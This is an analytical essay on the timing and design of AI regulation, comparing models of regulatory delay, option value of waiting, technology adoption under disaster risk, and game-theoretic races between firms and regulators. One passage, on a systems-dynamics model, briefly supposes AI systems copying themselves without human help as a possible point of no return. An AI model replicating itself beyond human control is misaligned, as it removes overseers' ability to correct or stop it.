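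It is also unclear what "starting earlier" would have required. Kim describes it as bringing forward the start of legislative discussions, but L ends when the law enters into force. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* shows that the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. For the same procedure to put the law in force a year earlier, the Commission would have had to propose it in the spring of 2020, two and a half years before this kind of product reached the public.

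### What the curves leave out

Kim's technology curve already stood at 20 per cent when ChatGPT launched, so it can rise only fivefold from there, whereas Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold every year. The curve takes its growth rate from compute but levels off within a few years, so each further year of delay adds at most 1 to the burden. Delay therefore matters less in the model than in the arithmetic of growing harm at the start of this section. The levelling off also makes the 64.2 per cent figure depend on the baseline. If a country's law took four years to enter into force, bringing it in a year sooner would reduce the burden by only 26 per cent.

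The model includes no downside to regulating too early. In the model, a law in force on the day ChatGPT launched would have cut the burden by 95 per cent, regardless of what it prohibited or how badly its drafters had predicted the technology.

The larger omission in Kim's model is feedback. Coverage rises on the same schedule whether AI does no harm or causes a disaster, and the technology spreads just as fast with complete regulation as with none. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that feedback is a defining feature of AI governance, because regulated firms learn and reorganise, often moving a risk elsewhere instead of removing it. The argument is conceptual and has no measurements behind it, but such adaptation would clearly change Kim's figures.

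Suppose firms offset a quarter of the coverage. Some of the technology then stays uncovered for the full 15 years, and the baseline burden triples to about 4.6. In this case, starting a year earlier would reduce the burden by 16 per cent, halving the rollout time would reduce it by 8 per cent, and eliminating the offset would reduce it by 67 per cent. Over a long period, preventing firms from getting round a rule can matter more than introducing it early.

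Kim's advice about guidelines doesn't follow from the model either. The 64.2 per cent figure comes from moving the entire coverage curve forward, including its binding rules. If guidelines had provided 10 per cent coverage from the day ChatGPT launched, and the Act had still followed its actual schedule, the burden would have fallen by only 8 per cent. Early guidelines would reduce the burden much more if they also brought the binding law forward, but would increase it if they delayed the law for long enough.

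### A longer rollout after 2026

The real rollout is longer than two years. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December 2027. This would make D 3.33 years, and the published formula, which Kim's code integrates numerically, gives a burden of 2.183, up 44.5 per cent. For high-risk AI built into other products, the rules apply from August 2028, which would make D four years and increase the burden by 67 per cent.

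Both percentages are calculated as if the whole Act had been postponed, but only part of it was. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the Act's prohibitions and its duties for general-purpose models continue to apply. If the postponed rules made up half of the Act's coverage, a delay to December 2027 would raise the burden by about 22 per cent. Nobody knows the right share, because the model cannot measure coverage.

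The result also depends on which delay includes the postponement. Someone could argue that the high-risk rules have started sixteen months late, in which case the extra time would belong in L and would raise the burden by 88 per cent.

The reasons for the postponement weaken the case for starting first and refining later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Kim treats L and D as independent, but a law that starts before the standards exist may need a longer rollout. If the Act had entered into force a year earlier but taken four years to roll out, the burden would have been 1.556, slightly worse than the baseline.

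### A model in which harm produces regulation

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (2026) includes the feedback that Kim's model lacks. The capacity and limiter described in the previous section are parts of this larger model. Will Petillo and colleagues built it for AI Safety Camp, a programme that supports research projects. They began with plain-language accounts of how AI development and politics affect each other, checked these against existing research, drew them as maps of causes, and then turned the maps into stocks and flows.

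The model has three layers. The reality layer contains the technology and the market that drives it. The perception layer contains present harms and the harms people expect in the future. The response layer contains the politics, where public concern, activism and industry influence shape national and international rules. These rules then restrain the growth of capabilities in the reality layer, completing the feedback loop.

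Four main loops run through these layers. In the first, a reinforcing loop, better AI attracts investment and provides better tools for building still better AI. In the second, safety researchers use the same advances to improve control over AI systems, but more capable systems are also harder to control, so the outcome depends on which effect grows faster. In the third, the regulatory loop, growing capabilities increase the risk of losing control and the harm to society, until public grievance leads to rules that limit capabilities. The fourth determines how well the third works, because activists help turn harm into regulation faster, while vested interests obstruct that process.

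An incident must pass through many steps before it affects a rule, and each step takes time and weakens the pressure for change. Alarmed experts, for example, may say little because they think regulation is hopeless or because the law gives whistleblowers weak protection. Some developments need a faster response than this process allows. A model is hard to recall once its developer has released it for download, and Petillo and colleagues regard AI systems able to copy themselves without human help as a possible point of no return.

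Lobbying forms its own reinforcing loop. As AI grows, more of the economy depends on it and firms have more money to spend on opposing limits, which allows further growth. Voluntary commitments can strengthen this loop by making binding rules seem unnecessary while setting a low standard that firms report on themselves. Kim favors soft law because it can start sooner, but in the model of Petillo and colleagues, a soft commitment may delay the binding rule. The loop also suggests that regulators should act early because their opponents become richer and more entrenched over time, an effect that Kim's curves don't include.

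### Speed and gain

One of Petillo and colleagues' two main conclusions is that anything that removes or greatly shortens a step in the chain is valuable. Even a seemingly mild transparency law, such as the proposed AI Risk Evaluation Act in the United States, could be important if it helps the government respond sooner to later incidents.

The other conclusion, which they consider even more important, is that the chain must amplify pressure to make up for its losses. Suppose there are five steps: incidents become known, people become angry, politicians feel pressure, a legislature passes a law and an authority enforces it. If each step passes on 70 per cent of the pressure, only 17 per cent survives. A reaction that would have been three times as strong as the growth of AI capabilities ends up half as strong as that growth, and the gap keeps growing however fast the steps are. The public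 could amplify the pressure by reacting to what an incident implies about the future as well as to the damage done, or politicians could do so by going further than voters demand.

Too much gain can make a delayed reaction too strong. When the delay and the doubling time are both six months, the upper limit on the reaction is 1.7 times the growth rate. In the five-step example, if one step doubled the pressure instead of losing 30 per cent of it, the final reaction would be about 1.4 times the growth rate, which is strong enough but below the limit. If two steps doubled it, the reaction would be about 4.1 times the growth rate, and regulation would swing between too much and too little by growing amounts. Public anger is hard to adjust that finely. A shorter delay raises the limit, so a faster response leaves room for more gain.

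These arguments rest on the model's structure, and the modelers acknowledge how little can be concluded from its numbers. Every quantity is on a scale from 0 to 1. For capabilities, 1 means full artificial general intelligence, the point at which many of the model's assumptions break down. The model represents incidents as a smooth rate instead of as separate events. The modelers had neither the time nor the tools for a sensitivity analysis, so when they describe transparency and the speed of incident response as among the variables with the most leverage, they are making a judgment from tracing the loops, without having varied each quantity to compare the effects.

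They also use the simulation's output as a consistency check. When a run gives a result they find implausible, they reconsider the logic that produced it. That is a sensible way to find gaps in an argument, and they report that it exposed many assumptions they had not noticed making. But a model that its builders revise until it looks plausible isn't evidence that their expectations were right. They also included only causal stories that bear on limiting capabilities, so the model is a poor guide to the downsides of such limits.

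### Whether transparency laws would shorten the response

Testing the claim about transparency would require measuring the separate parts of the delay. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI in robots and other machines, proposes two useful measures: reporting latency, the time until an authority learns of an event, and institutional response time. A reporting law acts directly on reporting latency. Bommasani and colleagues think it could sometimes shorten response time too, because an existing regulator may already have the power to deal with a reported problem without a new law.

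Even a slightly shorter delay could prevent a lot of harm. Suppose that the three-year delay at the start of this section includes six months for detection. If mandatory reporting cut detection to one month, the total number of incidents before the rule took effect would fall from about 5,450 to about 3,000, although the regulator would still be far too slow to control something that doubles every six months.

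The saving depends on firms reporting incidents. The AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious ones, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines how well this duty works. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. It also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, because the duty depends on one definition whose scope is unclear. It recommends reading the law more broadly and giving firms stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

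## The case for waiting until harms are better understood

The earlier an authority writes a rule, the less it knows about the harm. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made this problem the focus of *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling quote the key passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, when people can still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

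The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why people know little about a new technology's effects at first. The technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only after people have deployed it widely and built it into social and economic life. By then they depend on it, as they came to depend on the internet's insecure protocols.

Supporters of waiting stress how little is known about a technology early on, whereas supporters of early action stress the difficulty of controlling it later. Collingridge wanted decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling list the proposed remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and preventing any one from becoming too entrenched. They complain that researchers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument.

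### What a regulator gains by waiting

The argument for waiting comes from an idea in finance. A firm considering a new factory may do better to wait until it knows whether customers want the product, because a factory is easier to delay than to undo. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that regulators have the same kind of option, so a rule's value should include its effect on their freedom to choose later as well as its immediate benefits. Rinehart adds that the United States already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, along with powers such as product recall, so the government can still respond without passing a new law.

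This flexibility has value only if the regulator will learn something that could change its decision and a mistaken rule is hard to undo. Supporters of waiting argue that both conditions hold.

Advocates of waiting argue that regulators who act before they understand a technology may target the wrong danger. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) describes how authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. AI moves faster than trains did, and according to Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, the drafters of the EU's AI Act repeatedly aimed at the current technical approach, but developers then moved on to another. Leicht thinks it would have been hard to classify the leading models a year later under SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that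 relied on compute thresholds.

An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that legal mistakes are hard to correct and that outdated rules shift investment from experiments to compliance. Firms that have already paid to comply may even defend an outdated rule against competitors that have not. But legislatures can change course, as the EU did when it postponed part of its AI Act.

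### A two-period example

Suppose an AI product harms people by one of two routes, which experts consider equally likely. If unregulated, the harm costs 200 in each of two years. A rule prevents all of the harm if it targets the right route and none otherwise. Each rule costs 100 a year in compliance and lost uses, and the legislature cannot repeal it within the two years. At the end of the first year, everyone learns which route is real. A correct rule that starts only then still leaves a quarter of the second year's harm, because some of the damage has become irreversible.

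If the regulator waits, harm costs 200 in the first year. In the second year, the correct rule costs 100 and the remaining harm costs 50, which brings the total for both years to 350.

If the regulator acts first and guesses correctly, it pays for one rule for two years, which costs 200. If it guesses wrongly, the first year costs 300, for a useless rule and the full harm, and the second year costs 250, for both rules and the remaining harm, for a total of 550. The average of 200 and 550 is 375, which is 25 more than the cost of waiting.

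If the harm doubled every six months, it would quadruple between the two years. With nothing else changed, the harm that a late rule cannot stop would rise from 50 to 200, and acting first would become better than waiting by 50. The table also shows the effect of changing other assumptions one at a time.

| Assumptions | Cost of acting first | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 375 | **350** |
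| Harm quadruples in the second year | **450** | 500 |
| Three quarters of second-year harm is irreversible | **425** | 450 |
| The legislature can repeal a wrong rule after a year | **325** | 350 |
| Experts are 60 per cent sure of the route | **340** | 350 |

The growth of harm matters here only because a late rule cannot stop all of it. If a late rule worked perfectly, waiting would be better by 50 however fast the harm grew between the two years. The case for waiting is strongest when the harm can be reversed but the law cannot. In the original example waiting is only slightly better, and easier repeal or slightly better knowledge would change the answer.

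The example also makes waiting look better than it is, because it assumes that the regulator learns the truth for free within a year and puts the correct rule into effect the same day.

### When time reveals the danger

Economists have built fuller models of this problem. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may prove disastrous. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. With probability p, the new technology will eventually prove to have many harmful uses. This disaster happens at a random time, at a rate of λ per year. Each sector using the technology then suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, and with probability η the sector cannot switch back.

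Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every quiet year makes one less likely. The probability changes at the rate

dp/dt = −λp(1 − p)

It is best for a sector to adopt the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > pλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the extra output the sector would gain now. Qₙ and Qₒ are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, which is the yearly chance of a disaster in which the sector cannot return to the old technology, multiplied by the total of its lost output under the old technology and the net damage from the new one. δ is the damage per unit of quality, gₙ and gₒ are the two growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

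Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. In the paper's example, p starts at 20 per cent, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors that adopt cannot switch back. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

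A better technology should spread more slowly because faster growth shrinks the term ρ − gₙ. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, raising growth from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent cuts the term from 0.014 to 0.002, which makes the discounted damage seven times as large. Future benefits also lose little of their value when growth is faster, so a short delay sacrifices little. However, faster growth brings the first adoption forward. With the example's numbers, the condition implies that the safest sectors should switch after about 9 years at the faster rate, compared with 18 at the slower one.

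The result holds only if the potential damage is large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth favours faster adoption. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, so it can represent a technology that speeds up economic growth by a percentage point or two, but not one that doubles output every few months.

### When use reveals the danger

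Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about harms at the same speed no matter how many sectors adopt the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and studies the opposite case, in which people discover harms only by using the technology.

Gans's model has two periods. Full use of AI brings a benefit B in each period, and if AI is harmful it also does damage H, which is larger than B. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability p and chooses how much to adopt. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the level of adoption, so 30 per cent adoption gives a 30 per cent chance of detecting the harm.

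If the planner can withdraw AI in the second period, full adoption is best whenever

p < (1 + w)B ÷ (H + wB)

where w is the weight given to the second period. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the inequality it comes from gives a plus.) Suppose that B is 1, H is 4 and w is 0.9. Without any learning, the planner should adopt AI only if p is below 25 per cent. With learning, the limit is 39 per cent. At 35 per cent the planner expects to lose 0.4 in the first period, but there is a 65 per cent chance that AI proves safe, and the expected later benefit is worth 0.585. The loss buys information.

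If the planner cannot withdraw AI, full adoption still reveals the truth, but too late to be useful. In the model's solution for the same numbers, the best level of adoption in the first period then depends heavily on p.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
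| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning more makes an optimistic planner more cautious, since it is better to delay some adoption until the evidence arrives. It makes a mildly pessimistic planner more willing to adopt AI, because a limited trial may show that it is safe.

The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about learning and reversal, and neither set of assumptions fits every harm. A laboratory can test an unreleased model to see whether it gives useful instructions for making a weapon. But Gans points out that laboratory tests can miss effects that depend on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless at first and have broader effects on behaviour after deployment. In education, generative AI may demotivate students at first but later give them new, personalised ways to learn, so an early test could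 make a useful tool look harmful.

Learning can also depend on effort. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which knowledge grows when a laboratory uses computing power for safety research. If the laboratory takes that power from customers and uses more of it early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 per cent in another, while capabilities arrive on the same dates. The starting risks are assumptions, but the model shows how much the value of waiting depends on how people use the time.

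### Waiting to regulate and slowing adoption

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a planner delays adopting a technology until its danger is clearer. This doesn't support delaying regulation, because private firms bear only part of the damage from a disaster and would adopt the technology too early without rules. A tax on use, with a rate that differs by sector, can correct this. If that is impractical, the government can ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, an arrangement the paper calls a regulatory sandbox.

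The tax follows the opposite schedule to a policy of waiting. In the example with 2.6 per cent growth, the correct tax is highest on the first day, when society knows least, and then declines, at first by about 1.4 per cent a year. Setting it still requires some early knowledge of which sectors could suffer most, and a regulator worried about the wrong danger might lack even that.

Gans offers more support for waiting. If harm shows up only in use and a government can reverse adoption, it makes sense to let people use AI and restrict it once harm appears. But the model assumes that the regulator acts immediately. If it needed the whole second period to pass a law, AI would stay in use throughout that period, and the reversible case would become the irreversible one. Slow lawmaking therefore weakens the argument for learning from use. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends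 small-scale experiments to find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

Another of Gans's models more directly supports acting later. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that holding firms liable for harm after it happens works better in many scenarios than restricting them in advance. Liability lets a court judge a harm that has already occurred. Firms still have to be able to predict that they will be held liable, because a firm that doesn't expect to pay has no reason to be careful. Liability is also limited by what firms can pay, and no firm can pay for a large enough catastrophe.

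*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns both from expanding a technology and from the passage of time, and that cannot reverse the expansion. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it either gains more than society if the technology is good or suffers less if it is bad. The policy that does best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, where the regulator caps how far the firm can expand in each period and resets the cap as evidence comes in.

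The cap works even though the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows. The firm wants to expand more than is good for society, so if it chooses to stay below the cap, it must have a good reason, and society benefits too. When the model has a finite set of technology levels, the cap is also the only policy, among those with the same worst-case guarantee, that the regulator would never want to abandon partway through. The model has a single firm, so it omits the risk that a competitor without a cap overtakes that firm.

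### The case for waiting on AI rules

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, made a detailed case for waiting in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay against SB 1047. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. In the essay, he gives three conditions that would have to hold for a government that waited for evidence to act too late. Future models would have to leap from doing little harm to causing catastrophes. They would have to be out of control, perhaps because a developer had released them for anyone to download. And governments would have to remain indifferent while all this happened, which Ball thought would probably take 6 to 18 months.

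Ball found the leap fairly believable but doubted the other two conditions. Developers of closed models can monitor their users, and a company would need to be fanatical about openness to release a model it knew to be catastrophic. Governments can move quickly when they feel threatened, as they did in the pandemic. If each of the three conditions had an even chance and they were independent, there would be a one in eight chance that waiting left it too late to act.

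One in eight is a lot when the harm is a catastrophe, so the argument depends on Ball being right that the real figure is much lower. The condition about governments is the weakest part, because even an alarmed government can take years to pass a law. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (September 2026) described an industry urgently warning of possible harm while President Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act.

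Besides raising concerns about cost, Ball told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that early control could lock society into a bad arrangement and bring about the world people wanted to avoid. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* offers a more hopeful precedent in commercial spaceflight, where US policymakers deliberately held back and the industry flourished. An obvious weakness of that comparison is that rocket passengers have accepted the danger, whereas AI can harm people who never chose to use it.

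By November 2026, the debate in Washington was less about whether to pass a law than about how much it should do. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) opposes heavy regulation but sees an opening for a light law that addresses the main concerns. Ball also makes exceptions, including for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections.

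Those exceptions answer a common objection. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that a government that demands strong evidence before passing any rule may block the transparency rules that would produce that evidence. Rinehart, too, thinks detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, call for a standard, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. Without such a system, a government could wait for years and learn very little.

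### How growth shortens the time for learning

The main objection to waiting is that exponential growth leaves little time in which learning is useful. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, notes that earlier technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to wide use, while advances in AI take months. The opportunity to govern may therefore close before the evidence is available.

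A simple calculation shows how strong this reply is. Suppose that a harm becomes intolerable when it reaches M times the level at which people can first detect it, and that it doubles every D months. If the government needs R months to decide on a rule and put it into effect, the time it can spend learning is

D × log₂(M) − R

Let M be 64, which is six doublings, and R be 30 months.

| Doubling time of the harm | Time from detectable to intolerable | Time left for learning |
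|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 years | 9.5 years |
| 1 year | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| 6 months | 3 years | 6 months |
| 4 months | 2 years | None: the government is 6 months late |

If a harm doubles every two years, a government loses nothing by studying it for several years, but if it doubles every four months, the government would have to start work on the rule six months before anyone could detect the harm. Accepting twice as much harm would give the government only four more months.

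Supporters of waiting could point out that a fast-growing harm also produces evidence faster, although most of that evidence comes late, along with most of the harm. A stronger argument would be to dispute the growth rate, because the measured doubling times are for computing power and test performance, not harm.

Leicht's point about moving targets complicates the case for waiting as well as the case for acting now. If developers change their technical approach every year or so, a rule written today may not fit next year's systems, but evidence gathered today may not apply to them either. A government that waits for the technology to settle might wait indefinitely.

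*Radical Optionality* concludes that governments should build their capacity to govern AI now, whether or not they expect the worst. In the formula, greater capacity means a smaller R. If the government in the example could decide on a rule and put it into effect in 12 months instead of 30, it would have two years instead of six months to learn about a harm that doubled every six months.

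## The case for sanctions only where competition makes firms unsafe

Some researchers want sanctions only where firms cut corners to keep up with rivals but would all be better off if none did. Sanctions would achieve nothing where an accident would cost firms so much that they would take care without any law. They would do damage if they discouraged risks that benefit the industry as a whole.

The main support for this view comes from evolutionary game models by The Anh Han of Teesside University and colleagues. In such models, players tend to copy strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread.

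### A race between two firms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race to dominate a market with AI. The race takes W rounds of development at normal speed, and the first firm to finish wins a prize B. In every round the firms also share revenue b in proportion to their speeds.

A firm that plays SAFE incurs a cost c each round and moves at speed 1, while a firm that plays UNSAFE avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed s, so it finishes in W/s rounds. But with probability p, the UNSAFE firm suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Firms that finish together share the prize.

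The model measures what each firm earns per round. If the prize is so large that revenue and costs hardly matter, the payoffs are:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe firm | B/2W | 0 |
| Unsafe firm | (1 − p) × sB/W | (1 − p) × sB/2W |

The s appears because an unsafe winner collects the prize in fewer rounds. The full matrix adds revenue and costs. Each round, two safe firms get b/2 − c each, and two unsafe firms get b/2 each. When a safe firm meets an unsafe one, the safe firm gets b/(s + 1) − c and the unsafe firm gets sb/(s + 1). The factor 1 − p applies to an unsafe firm's revenue too.

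With the paper's values of 10,000 for B, 100 for W and 1.5 for s, and a setback risk of 0.6, two safe firms earn 50 each per round. If one turns unsafe, it earns 60 and its rival earns nothing. If both are unsafe, each earns only 30.

Now suppose that 100 firms meet in pairs like this. From time to time, a firm compares its average earnings with those of another firm and copies that firm's strategy with probability

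1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × lead))

The lead is how much more the other firm earns, and β is how strongly firms respond to it. With β at 0.1, a firm has a 73 per cent chance of copying another that leads by 10. In a population of safe firms, the first to turn unsafe has a lead of about 10, so others soon follow. Eventually nearly all firms are unsafe and earn 30, down from 50 when all were safe. Firms also occasionally switch strategy at random, so the population can still leave this state.

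### The zone that needs regulation

Firms are better off all safe than all unsafe if B/2W is larger than (1 − p) × sB/2W, which means

p > 1 − 1/s

Copying has a different threshold. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, a safe firm averages B/4W and an unsafe firm averages (1 − p) × 3sB/4W. The safe firm earns more if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

In a large population, this comparison shows which strategy is more likely to take over from the other. With s at 1.5, the thresholds are 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33 and 1 − 1/4.5 = 0.78, the same figures that Han and colleagues give. They divide the possible risks into three zones:

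- **Innovation zone (p below 0.33):** firms take risks and are better off for it.
- **Dilemma zone (p from 0.33 to 0.78):** firms take risks but would be better off if all of them were safe.
- **Compliance zone (p above 0.78):** the risk is so high that firms choose safety themselves.

| Setback risk | Earnings if all firms are safe | Earnings if all are unsafe | What copying favours |
|---|---|---|---|
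| 0.1 | 50 | 67.5 | Unsafe |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | Unsafe |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | Safe |

Only the dilemma zone needs regulation, and the payoffs suggest that the right remedy there varies with the level of risk. Up to a risk of 0.67, a firm gains by turning unsafe whatever its rival does. Between 0.67 and 0.78, it would prefer to stay safe if it were sure its rival would too. At a risk of 0.75, for example, a firm with a safe rival earns 50 by staying safe and 37.5 by turning unsafe. In this range, a regulator that could assure each firm of the other's safety might need few sanctions.

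More competitors make the dilemma zone larger. With N firms in each race, the upper threshold becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The lower threshold doesn't change.

| Speed of an unsafe firm | Lower threshold | Upper threshold, two firms | Upper threshold, five firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
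| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

With five firms, an unsafe firm is more likely to win. The zone is widest when skipping safety saves little time, because even a small lead wins the whole prize, while the industry as a whole gains little from the extra speed.

### Why a long race is different

In a very long race, the prize hardly matters. A prize of 10,000 spread over a million rounds is worth 0.01 a round, compared with revenue of 4, so firms care about their share of each round's revenue.

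Retaliation becomes effective in a long race. Han and colleagues include a conditional strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. In a short race this does not help, because the unsafe rival keeps its early lead and wins the prize. In a long race, the unsafe firm enjoys its larger share of revenue for only one round before its rival speeds up too. Detection also becomes more important. The model includes a chance that an unsafe firm is caught and loses that round's revenue, which is trivial beside a large prize but serious when revenue is the only reward.

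The policy advice can therefore reverse. With revenue of 4, a safety cost of 1 and no detection, firms are better off all being safe only if the risk is above 0.5, but the conditional strategy beats the unsafe one once the risk exceeds 0.25. Between these values, firms are more cautious than is best for them as a group, and the paper concludes that regulators should encourage them to take more risks.

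That conclusion is fragile because the payoff matrix assigns none of the risk of a setback to a conditional firm that turns unsafe in retaliation. If that firm bore the same risk as its rival, its threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 and the overcautious range would disappear. The paper's appendix reports the same result when a setback hits both firms equally.

### What happens when every risk is punished

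In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) return to the short race and add safe firms that punish unsafe rivals. A firm might report a rival's misconduct or refuse to share research with it. This slows the rival but also takes some of the punisher's time.

Suppose that punishment lowers the unsafe firm's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. The punisher is now faster and wins the race. This reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, as intended. But it also makes safety the more profitable choice for firms in the innovation zone, where the industry earns more by taking risks. At a setback risk of 0.1, a complete switch from unsafe to safe would reduce earnings by 26 per cent, from 67.5 to 50.

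Rewards avoid this problem. In another version of the model, some safe firms help other safe firms speed up. In the innovation zone, safe firms that accept help without giving any displace the helpers. Unsafe firms then displace these free-riders, so useful risk-taking survives. In the dilemma zone, rewards usually reduce unsafe behaviour less than punishment does. Han and colleagues therefore think rewards are the safer choice when the risk is unknown, and sanctions may work better when it is known to be high.

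### Sanctions for broken promises

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose a way to use sanctions without first estimating the risk. Before each race, two firms each decide whether to promise to act safely. The agreement takes effect only if both promise, and only a firm that breaks it is sanctioned. A firm that openly refuses to promise can take risks without punishment.

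This reduces unsafe behaviour even though any firm can opt out, because firms willing to promise act unsafely when their rival refuses. In the earlier example, with a risk of 0.6, two firms that keep their promise earn 50 each. A firm that refuses faces an unsafe rival and earns 30, instead of the 60 it could have earned against a safe one. Promising is therefore the better strategy, and it spreads. With a risk of 0.1, two firms that refuse earn 67.5 each, so refusal spreads instead. Ignoring the cost of making an agreement, promising is the better strategy when the risk is above 1 − 1/s, which is exactly when safety is better for the industry.

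The results are similar whether the other firm or an outside institution imposes the sanction. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022), an overview of this research, compares unconditional sanctions with sanctions for broken promises across the range of speeds and risks. Unconditional sanctions reduce unsafe behaviour in both the dilemma zone and the innovation zone, while sanctions for broken promises reduce it mainly in the dilemma zone.

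The scheme needs effective sanctions. If punishing burdens the punisher heavily compared with its effect, some firms promise safety and then cheat. Cheating is also easy to catch in the model, because the other firm or the institution always sees an unsafe move and responds in the next round.

A more serious weakness is that these models count only what the firms earn. The 2019 paper considers setbacks that also hurt the rival, which leaves the thresholds for a short race unchanged, but it doesn't count harm to the public. Suppose that a setback also does damage to outsiders worth D times the prize. Safety is then better for society when

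p > (1 − 1/s) ÷ (1 + D)

With s at 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.17 if the outside damage equals the prize, and to 0.03 if the damage is nine times the prize. Firms would still refuse to promise at any risk below 0.33, because the damage doesn't reduce their earnings. Voluntary promises can therefore solve the regulator's information problem when firms bear the harm themselves, but much of the case for regulating AI concerns harm to other people.

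### Regulators who may not do their job

In the race models, whoever imposes a sanction does so reliably. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, drop this assumption and make regulators players alongside AI developers and users. The regulators might be private auditors, and they receive funding only when people use AI. Enforcement costs them money, so in the basic model they always earn more by not enforcing, however severe the penalty for developers. Developers then make unsafe AI, which people use only if it still benefits them.

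One remedy is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. When everyone uses AI, enforcement pays if

share of unsafe developers × (reward − cost of punishing) > cost of enforcement

In one simulation, the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5 and enforcement costs 0.5, so regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers gain from being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce. The result is a cycle in which the balancing loop undermines itself. Enforcement makes developers safe, which leaves regulators with nobody to catch and no reward, so they stop enforcing and unsafe development returns.

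The other remedy is conditional trust, in which users adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation, so a regulator that stops enforcing loses its funding. Adoption by all users is worth 4 to a regulator. If enforcement costs 0.5, enforcing is worthwhile for the regulator as long as more than one user in eight trusts conditionally, even when every developer is safe. If enforcement costs 5, funding alone cannot cover it, and conditional trust fails. It can also make matters worse, because users then reject AI that would have done them some good despite being unsafe.

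Detection is generous in this model. An enforcing regulator catches every unsafe developer, and users know each regulator's record before they decide.

### Paying regulators to stay alert

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, combine the race model with competing private regulators. Governments would set safety targets, and AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator to show that they meet those targets. A high-quality regulator invests in good tests and detects unsafe behaviour with some probability, while a low-quality one saves the money and detects nothing. Companies know which kind they have before they choose how to behave.

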